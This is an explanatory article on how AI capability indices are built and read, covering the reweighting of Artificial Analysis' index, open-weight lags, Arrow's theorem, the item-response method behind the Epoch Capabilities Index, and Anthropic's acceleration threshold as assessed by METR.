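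Removing saturated questions from a test is sensible, but it makes the remaining differences between models look larger, as the change to CritPt shows. The full test has 70 questions, and Artificial Analysis removed 30 that seven leading models had solved in every attempt. If Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro could both solve those 30 as well, they would score 78% and 69% on the full test, a gap of 9 points, compared with 16 points on the remaining 40 questions.

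Artificial Analysis emphasised that 60% of the new index comes from tests with private questions or answers. Developers can tune models more easily to public tests than to private ones, so the private tests might have exposed a weakness in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which could explain part of the FrontierCode and CritPt results. But HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which account for more than half of the gap, are public.

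This was not the first time that a new version changed the scores of existing models:

| Model | Under an earlier version | Under a later version |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 (April 2026) | 44 (July) |
| Kimi K3 | 60 (before version 4.3) | 44 (version 4.3, September) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 (before version 4.3) | 51 (version 4.3, September) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 (version 4.3.2, October) | 46 (version 5, October) |
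| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 (version 4.3.2, October) | 58 (version 5, October) |

The figures for Kimi K2.6 come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) and its 2026 announcement of Kimi K3, which scored 13 points higher. *India's IT services industry could get a slice of the AI revenue*, an article in the Indian newspaper Mint, compared Kimi K3's 60 with Claude Opus 5's 63 and concluded that open models were no longer far behind on broad benchmarks. The newsletter The Code reported that the two models were 7 points apart under version 4.3. Raschka stores each score with its version number and date because comparing scores across versions mixes changes in the models with changes in the tests.

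### How robust the gap is

The handbook's last major step is to vary the builder's choices and see how much the result changes. The published scores allow this for some weights. The table below shows Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro after changing the weight of one or more tests and scaling the others so that the total remains 100%:

| Weights | Lead of Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|
| Version 5 as published | 12 |
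| HLE-Diamond at 20% instead of 10% | 14 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 at 20% instead of 10% | 11 |
| Without HLE-Diamond | 10 |
| Without Terminal-Bench-Science | 10 |
| Without either | 7 |
| Science group only | 21 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 only | About 0 |

Small changes to the weights move the lead by only a point or two, and reducing it to 7 requires removing two tests. The direction of the lead is therefore fairly reliable for a mix of tasks like that in version 5, but for a buyer with a particular kind of work, the gap could be anywhere from zero to more than 20 points.

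The tests also have few tasks (70 in Terminal-Bench-Science and 40 in the CritPt subset), so a few lucky successes can change a score noticeably. A rough calculation from the number of tasks gives the 12-point gap a standard error of about 2 points. If the previous version was about as precise, its 3-point gap could easily have been due to chance.

The choice of effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, affects the score more than most changes of weights do. In version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, a gap almost twice its lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04 between those settings. At the lowest setting, it scores one point below the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort.

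Headlines normally quote the score at the highest effort setting, which is appropriate for judging the best a model can do but less useful to someone with a fixed budget. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at its maximum setting, which cost $1.27 per task. The new tests also widened the gap between scores at the lowest and highest settings, from 20 to 29 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 10 to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

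The open-weight gap also depends on which models count as open. Kimi K3.1 Pro could not be downloaded on the day it launched. The best models with published weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, a gap of 26 points. Not everyone who downloads a model can run it, either. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a September report from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, put the best open model that fits on one server 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on one graphics processor 23 points below.

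### The gap in months

Index points mean little to most readers, so many analysts express the gap between open and proprietary models as time, measured by how long ago a proprietary model matched today's best open one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its own Epoch Capabilities Index, which it fits with a statistical model. Its earlier estimate was three months, or about 7 points. The gap grew by about a seventh in points and by a third in months, though both figures are rounded.

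If leading models improve steadily, the two units are related by a simple formula:

$$\text{gap in points} = \text{lag in months} \times \text{leaders' gain in points per month}$$

If followers stay three months behind, the gap is 6 points when the leaders gain 2 points a month and 12 points when they gain 4. Faster progress can thus widen the gap in points even when the lag in time is constant. In practice, new models arrive at irregular intervals, so the gap in points tracks the lag only loosely. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, calculates lags on the Artificial Analysis index. GLM-5.2 was 9 points and 3.4 months behind the leader in June 2026, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was 8 points but only 2.2 months behind in April.

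A lag in months has an advantage over a gap in points: stretching or compressing the scale cannot change it, because it depends only on the order of the models and their release dates. But the choice of tests can change that order, and therefore the lag. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private ones and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

Changing the tests every few months also makes it hard to trace a lag back in time. Alongside version 5, Artificial Analysis launched a Progress Index, which uses item response theory to place models released years apart on one scale. *AI Trends* uses the Progress Index for charts of progress over time and the Intelligence Index for comparing current models.

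Raschka used the Progress Index for a study published in December 2026. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary, Raschka took the date on which each open model's weights became public and looked for an earlier proprietary model with at least the same score. The lags at release were mostly between two and six months:

| Open-weight model | Lag at release |
|---|---|
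| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

On 3 December, the date of Raschka's snapshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, with 337 points against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier, at the beginning of September. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 64 days into that period. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) used the 93-day figure for how quickly Moonshot AI had caught up, but catching up took at most 64 days, because the model was already available for the remaining 29.

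The lag of the best open model grows by a day every day until a better open model is released. Raschka's figures, measured at release, therefore tend to be lower than an average over all days, such as Epoch's. However, for each day, Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* finds the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than the best open one. This shortens the measured lag, because an open model can count as level with a proprietary model that scores slightly higher.

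An open model's gap can appear to grow in points while shrinking in time. In September, the Mozilla report put the best open model 3 points behind on the Intelligence Index and about 4.4 months behind on METR's data. In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points and 64 days behind, a gap four times as large in points but about half as large in time. These figures are not evidence of either trend, because they come from two versions of the index and two different measures of time.

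Models at the same level on an overall index can also differ widely on individual tests. The Progress Index puts Kimi K3.1 Pro at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had already reached, but Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 37% on HLE-Diamond and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 60%. Two months is a reasonable summary of Kimi K3.1 Pro's overall lag at release, but a poor estimate of how soon an open model will match a leading proprietary one on a particular task, such as dangerous biology or tax work.

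### Combining rankings

If scores from different tests have no common unit, a leaderboard could use only the rankings and treat each test as a voter. This removes the problem of normalisation, but it creates another that students of elections have known since the eighteenth century. Suppose that three tests rank three models as follows:

| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
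| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B on two of the three tests, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so majority rule produces a cycle instead of a ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

The Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, awards points for each place. It always gives a ranking, though it may contain ties, but the result can depend on models that have no chance of winning. Suppose that three tests rank the models A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. With two points for first place and one for second, B wins with 7 points to A's 6. C ranks below B on every test, yet if its developer withdraws it, A wins because it ranks above B on three of the five tests.

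In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method has some such defect. When there are at least three models, no rule for combining complete rankings into one can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives a consistent ranking whatever the individual tests show.
- If every test ranks A above B, so does the combined ranking.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the tests rank those two, and not on other models.
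- No single test always decides the result.

Using scores instead of ranks helps only if the scores are comparable. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when differences within each voter's scale are meaningful but cannot be compared between voters. For benchmarks, someone therefore has to decide how many points on a coding test are worth one point on a physics test. A weighted average then meets all of Arrow's conditions, provided the conversion does not depend on which models are compared. Artificial Analysis' fixed Elo range helps with this, but SemiAnalysis divides by the best result, which violates the third condition.

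The theorem matters less when tests mostly agree, because any sensible rule will rank a model higher if it is ahead on every test. But the tests disagree at the top of the version 5 table. Claude Opus 5.5 leads three of the nine evaluations, GPT-6 Astra leads two, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder Full lead one each. Any of these six models could rank first if a test it leads were given enough weight. Readers can at least apply their own weights when a leaderboard publishes its component scores.

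## One scale from many tests: the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI, estimates the difficulty of each test and the capability of each model together. So, unlike the usual weighted average, it does not need results from every model on the same tests, and its builders do not have to replace tests that become too easy. It now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

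Three mathematics benchmarks show why this is useful. GSM8K consists of school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME is a practice competition exam, and FrontierMath contains much harder problems. Here are some scores collected by Epoch AI:

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (February 2023) | 11% | | |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | |
| o3 (April 2025) | | 84% | 10% |
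| GPT-5 (August 2025) | | 91% | 27% |

GSM8K separates the first two models clearly but leaves little room above GPT-4's score. OTIS Mock AIME separates GPT-4 from o3, but o3 and GPT-5 are close together near the top. No test in the table has a score for both LLaMA-7B and GPT-5, so comparing them requires going through the models in between.

### How overlapping results make one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, described the method behind the index. It is based on item response models, which researchers in education developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

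$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where σ is the logistic curve, *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. The slope *α*, also called the benchmark's discrimination, sets how steeply the score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

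The formula is easier to use in log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds of the score} = \alpha_b(C_m - D_b)$$

Suppose two models score 27% and 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The log-odds are about −1 and 2, so the models are about 3 units apart. If the slope were 2, the same scores would put them about 1.5 units apart.

Now suppose three models take two tests, both with a slope of 1:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
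|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | |
| B | 88% | 12% |
| C | | 50% |

The easy test puts B 3 units above A, and the hard test puts C 2 units above B. So C is 5 units above A, although they have no test in common. The results for B also show that the hard test is 4 units harder than the easy one. We can then predict the missing scores. C should get about 98% on the easy test and A less than 1% on the hard one.

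We can also work out the slopes from the overlap. If B and C both take a third test and their log-odds differ by 4 instead of 2, that test has a slope of 2.

Real results never agree this neatly, because a model may do well on one test and badly on another of similar difficulty. The fitting program therefore finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They didn't give the program release dates or computing power, so the formula doesn't force newer models to score higher.

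In November 2026, Epoch replaced the original fit with a Bayesian one, which produces a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. If scores on a benchmark typically miss the curve by 10 percentage points around 50%, the formula assumes a typical miss of 6 points around 90%. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about its capability.

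The choice of benchmarks affects the weights, even though nobody sets them by hand. Most item response models use the answers to individual questions, while this one uses only each benchmark's average score. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its influence. Epoch's current list has four FrontierMath entries, an old and a new version of each of two difficulty levels. This probably gives FrontierMath more influence than a single entry would, at least for models with scores on several of the four.

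### Sharp and blunt tests

The same progress can look very different on two equally difficult tests. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
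| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index gains 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. Its odds of success roughly double on WeirdML and rise about eightfold on ARC-AGI. The same improvement would look like a breakthrough to someone who follows only ARC-AGI and a moderate gain to someone who follows only WeirdML.

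The index corrects for this by dividing by the slope. A steep test separates models near its difficulty very well, but it saturates quickly and is almost useless for models far above or below that level. A shallow test works over a wider range but is less precise.

### What is conventional in the scale

Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, because the differences would stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would also leave them unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine the scale's zero or unit, so someone has to choose them.

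Ho and colleagues gave an older benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch's public index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One index point is thus a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Here is how the choice affects comparisons, using Epoch AI's estimates from September 2026 for the public index:

| | Ho and colleagues | Public index |
|---|---|---|
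| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2.65 | 150 |
| GPT-5 ÷ Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.46 | 1.15 |
| Gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 ÷ gap from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 | 1.25 | 1.19 |

GPT-5 scores 46% above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one scale and 15% above it on the other, but neither percentage is meaningful. The ratio of one gap between scores to another is almost the same on both scales, and would be exactly the same if the two fits had used the same data. In Stevens's terms, the formula produces an interval scale.

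The two reference models have no margin of error, because Epoch measures all the others relative to them. The other models' scores can change when new results arrive. In an earlier set of estimates, Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2, but by September 2026, GPT-5.2 was ahead by a fraction of a point. Their confidence intervals overlapped widely both times, so neither set of estimates showed which model was better.

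The spacing between models is also partly a convention, because it depends on the choice of a logistic curve. On a test with a slope of 1, the logistic curve makes the step from 50% to 88% twice as large as the step from 27% to 50%. Statisticians sometimes use an asymmetrical S-shaped curve instead, the complementary log-log, which would make the step from 50% to 88% only 1.4 times as large as the other but keep the models in the same order.

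The choice of curve probably matters little for the broad picture. Index values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a chart of the ranks alone, which discards the spacing between models, would look similar. The choice matters more for claims that one release was a bigger advance than another.

A more doubtful assumption is that every benchmark follows the same curve, only shifted or stretched. On a benchmark where half the questions are very easy and the other half very hard, scores would climb to 50%, stay there while models improved a great deal, then climb again. The logistic curve has no such plateau. If each benchmark's curve could have its own shape, the results would determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

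Epoch AI says that only differences between ECI values are meaningful. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. Epoch adds that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. It also considers the absolute slope of the trend meaningless, but treats a change in slope as a sign of faster or slower progress.

That last use depends most on how the scale is spaced. If equal distances on the scale do not represent equal gains in capability, a bend in the trend may come from the scale. Even a perfect scale of success on benchmark questions would not necessarily measure capability in general, for the reasons given in the first section.

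### The disputed acceleration of 2024

Epoch has repeatedly found that the leading models began to improve faster in 2024. The estimates differ in how they divide the data:

| Estimate | Slower period | Faster period | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, before and after April 2024 | 0.35 units a year | 0.69 units a year | 1.95 |
| Epoch's index, before and after April 2024 | About 8 points a year | About 15 points a year | About 1.9 |
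| Epoch's September 2026 update, non-reasoning and reasoning models | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2.3 |

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. The first, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated break in the first two rows. They could still have caused the break, because its date is hard to estimate from a few leading models, but the timing matches less closely than it first appears.

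The estimate for the slower period is also less certain. Epoch AI advises caution with estimates for models from before 2023, and the second row includes such models. The September update leaves them out, but the interval for its GPT-4 estimate still runs from 121 to 130, which is wider than the progress the update measures in a year.

Ho and colleagues tested their method of finding such breaks on simulated data. The method usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but when there was no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating a reported acceleration as a reason to look for other evidence.

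Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration by fitting eight kinds of trend to four measures and checking how well each trend predicted later results. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best description was a separate straight line for reasoning models, which began with a jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. Several other accelerating curves also fit well, so the exact rate remained uncertain.

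WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that companies had not trained their models for WeirdML's unusual conditions, which allow five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A change is also hard to detect because only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models.

#### Could the tests have caused the bend?

At least part of this acceleration may come from the tests rather than the models. Benchmark designers want tests that separate the current leading models, and AI companies want models that do well on the tests people watch, so tests and models influence each other.

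Suppose that models steadily gain 4 units a year in mathematics and 1 unit a year in everything else. Tests that weight the two equally show progress of 2.5 units a year. Switching to tests that are four-fifths mathematics raises measured progress to 3.4 units a year, an apparent acceleration of 36%, although models are not improving any faster at either.

Something like this shift happened. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models.

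Epoch's formula can correct for some of the effect. Models that took both old and new tests would have scores further apart on the new ones, so the fit would give the new tests steeper slopes. Benchmarks released since 2024 did have steeper slopes, by a factor of about 1.5 on average. But the original fit also penalized large slopes, and without that penalty the factor was about 2.

If 2 was the right factor and the fit used 1.5, gaps measured on the newer tests would look about a third too large (2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33). By this rough calculation, the penalty could explain only part of a near doubling in speed. The shift towards mathematics and coding could explain more, but its size is unknown. Steeper slopes don't prove a distortion, because a new test may contain questions of more similar difficulty.

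The agreement with the other measures is weaker support than it seems, because they may share the problem. In the mathematics index, the only benchmark from before 2024 has a slope 30–40% lower than the newer, harder ones. METR's task suite also combines different kinds of test. Scores on it began to rise faster after passing about 25%, roughly where the suite moves from very short software tasks to longer ones.

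Long tasks usually contain many steps that must all succeed, so their success rate climbs more steeply as models improve, as with the ten-token answers in the dispute over emergence. Steady improvement could therefore produce an upward bend at the join. *How to game the METR plot* also reports a difference between short and long tasks. Success falls linearly with the logarithm of task length for tasks under a minute, but not for longer tasks.

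A join of this kind could also help explain why the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 shrank when METR changed the model's failures on short tasks to successes. After that change, the fitted curve would no longer have been a compromise between two kinds of task.

The WeirdML result fits both explanations. WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope and no join between tests, so it would not show an artefact of changing tests. It would also not show a real acceleration that came from training models on other kinds of task.

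The acceleration is therefore fairly well supported for mathematics and programming, but much less so for AI capability in general. Epoch warns that the three measures that show acceleration are concentrated in those two fields, where computers can check answers automatically. Running one broad set of tests on models from before and after 2024 would do more to settle the question than adding more indices built from the same benchmarks. The dispute matters in practice because Anthropic uses an internal version of the index to watch for a change in its own rate of progress.

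### A straight line in points, an exponential curve in hours

Since reasoning models arrived, Epoch's index for the leading models has risen in nearly a straight line, while METR's time horizon has grown exponentially. The two charts mostly show the same AI progress on different scales, even though they appear to conflict.

Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons and found a close relation between capability and the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit):

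$$\text{horizon in minutes} \approx e^{3.69C - 4.58}$$

The formula gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, close to METR's 50% horizons. The horizon doubles whenever *C* rises by 0.19 (ln 2 ÷ 3.69), or about 4.5 points on the public index. Epoch AI rounds this to five points per doubling. Naam applied the same rule to the 80% horizon. This is reasonable if the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, but less reliable for a single model.

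| Rise in the index | Horizon multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 |
| 10 points | 4 |
| 20 points | 16 |
| 40 points | 256 |

A rise of 14 points a year in the index corresponds to 2.8 doublings of the time horizon. At that rate, horizons would grow about sevenfold a year, doubling about every four months, which is very close to METR's own trend since 2023. At the earlier rate of 6 points a year, they would grow by a factor of about 2.3 a year.

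The similarity comes partly from the formulas. METR's model also uses a logistic curve, but it replaces Epoch's capability with the logarithm of the horizon, and difficulty with the logarithm of task length. METR also fits a separate slope for each AI model, while Epoch fits one for each benchmark. The close relation between the results is still an empirical finding, because the two organisations mostly use different tasks.

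The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 looks much larger on METR's scale than on Epoch's. Measured in minutes of METR's time horizon, it was larger than all previous progress combined. On Epoch's index, the score rose from 150 to 155, a quarter of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. By the five-point rule, a rise of that size should correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, which is between the growth METR measured in the 80% horizon and in the 50% horizon.

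Neither chart can show on its own whether progress is "steady" or "explosive". If horizons double at regular intervals, we should expect both a straight line on the index and an upward curve on METR's linear chart. So the curve doesn't show that the growth rate is rising, and the straight line isn't evidence against explosive growth in hours. Hours have grown explosively, and someone deciding how long a task to give a model may reasonably care about them.

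Changing the axis cannot settle the dispute over whether the rate of progress changed in 2024. If the index starts rising faster, METR's time horizons should start doubling more often, and their trend line should bend upwards even on a logarithmic axis.

Uncertainty also looks different on the two scales. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had an index value of 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The width of that interval is only 4% of the index value, but by the five-point rule its two ends differ by a factor of about 2.4 in hours.

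Researchers have begun to use the index to measure gaps between models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used it to measure how far the models in academic papers were behind the best available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, which they describe as about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Comparing gaps this way is a sensible use of an interval scale.

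The same 10.45-point gap corresponds to a time horizon about four times shorter. It equals nine months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year, or 21 months at the earlier rate of 6. The gap also depends on which papers are included. Among the 746 that stated when the testing took place and used a model with an index value, the median gap was 3.52 points.

### More than one dimension

A single scale only makes sense if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, and mostly they are. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 would mean that both benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

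These correlations make current models look more alike than they are. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, so including both old and new ones raises the correlation, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Similarly, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 2 to 12, but hardly at all among children of the same age.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models, to look for further dimensions. The first component gave positive weight to every major benchmark and accounted for about half of the variation. The second was only borderline statistically significant. Its value was high for models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest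 values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

The one-dimensional model's errors show a similar pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

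Epoch offers two explanations for the dominant first component. One underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or many separate abilities may rise together because customers want all of them and companies pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but under the second explanation a model would gain little on tasks that nobody had trained it for. The "Claudiness" component is weak evidence for the second explanation.

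Other researchers disagree about the number of dimensions. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023. Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found only one.

The case for several dimensions is much stronger when humans are included. Most people do very well on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI and score close to chance on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Many AI models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can capture how people compare with them on both tests.

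An extension of Epoch's model in 2026 therefore used four scales and fitted groups of people alongside the AI models. It predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did. The results for the leading models in summer 2026 depended on the ability in question:

| Scale | Typical tests | Leading models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
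| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Difficult science and mathematics questions | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks on a computer | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question-answering tests | Reading and common-sense questions | Unknown, because nobody had run the tests on recent models |

These results are less certain than they may look in the table. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and without extra assumptions the fitting program found several incompatible solutions. The researchers had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as generalists on every scale, and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of ten runs gave a different answer about the human groups, and some forecasts of when AI would overtake those groups shifted by years. The second scale also rewards knowing facts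 from many fields, so a lead on it does not mean that models are better scientists.

More scales can therefore reveal differences that a single score can't show, but they need more data. Epoch has taken a more modest approach, with separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model that scores 160 overall. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model can have a low general score despite being very capable in its own field.

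A high general score also does not guarantee good results at work. In November 2026, Epoch tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The six included the two models at the top of the index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

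## A doubled rate of progress: one index as a warning sign at Anthropic

Anthropic treats the slope of a capability index as a warning sign. Under the company's safety policy, a threshold is crossed if its models start to improve about twice as fast as they used to and AI is the likely cause.

Speed matters because safeguards take time to build. If the rate of progress doubles and a company needs a year to develop and test protection against a new danger, its models will advance as much in that year as they previously would have in two. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the pace of progress determines how quickly the risks increase. A speed-up that comes from AI itself is more worrying, because each model could then help build its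 successor sooner.

### What the threshold requires

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out when the company must take extra precautions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold in the version that took effect in July 2026. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

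Progress can count as doubled when compared with the average past rate but not when compared with the "fastest sustained" rate. Suppose that before AI began to help, an index rose by 12 points a year on average and by 15 a year during its best long stretch. If it now rises by 27 points a year, progress is 2.25 times as fast as the average but only 1.8 times as fast as the best stretch.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. A private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and that METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it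 plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have told readers more than "less than 2", though both accurately describe 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

### METR's assessment

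METR published that review on 5 November alongside a much larger study. METR's staff had spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, studying Anthropic's internal data. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes METR's list of the material they saw, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training-compute figures, headcounts, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR's staff did not try out the unreleased models.

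Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's reason, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that the details could help other developers speed up. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The public can therefore examine METR's estimate from the index but has to take much of the rest on trust.

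The index is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which infers models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulty from overlapping results. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the online guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to Epoch's public data, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

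To look for acceleration, analysts fit two straight lines to the scores of successive models, one on each side of a breakpoint, and divide the slopes:

$$\text{slope ratio} = \frac{\text{points per year after the breakpoint}}{\text{points per year before it}}$$

This ratio does not depend on the index's arbitrary zero and unit. With a breakpoint in October 2025, METR found a slope ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's models had therefore made about as much progress on benchmarks in the year to October 2026 as in the previous two years.

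The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and from the spacing of the scale, which depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that other assumptions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. A ratio of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Bends in Epoch's own index have the same problem, but here a company's safety policy depends on the answer.

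METR's overall judgement also drew on the interviews and on the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Some members of the team disagreed, but most concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

### From 1.7 to 12

Several other figures for Anthropic's acceleration were in circulation by then:

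| Figure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 1.7 | Growth of Anthropic's index after and before the break, without the newest unreleased models |
| 1.9 | The same, with those models |
| About 2 | METR's judgement of the pace of progress on well-specified tasks, from all its evidence |
| 8 | Code merged per engineer per day in spring 2026 and in 2024 |
| About 12 | Employees' own productivity with AI and without it |

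The figure of 1.7 comes from the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's published report on that model's capabilities and risks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, according to METR, the figure differs from 1.9 because METR added data from new models that Anthropic had not yet released. The two estimates are well within each other's margin of error, but 1.9 rounds to 2, while 1.7 is usually described as "less than double".

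Anthropic says the figure of 8 almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

The 12 comes from informal polls on the company's Slack, in which staff voted with emoji reactions. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that this was double what employees had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's staff surveys for their small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

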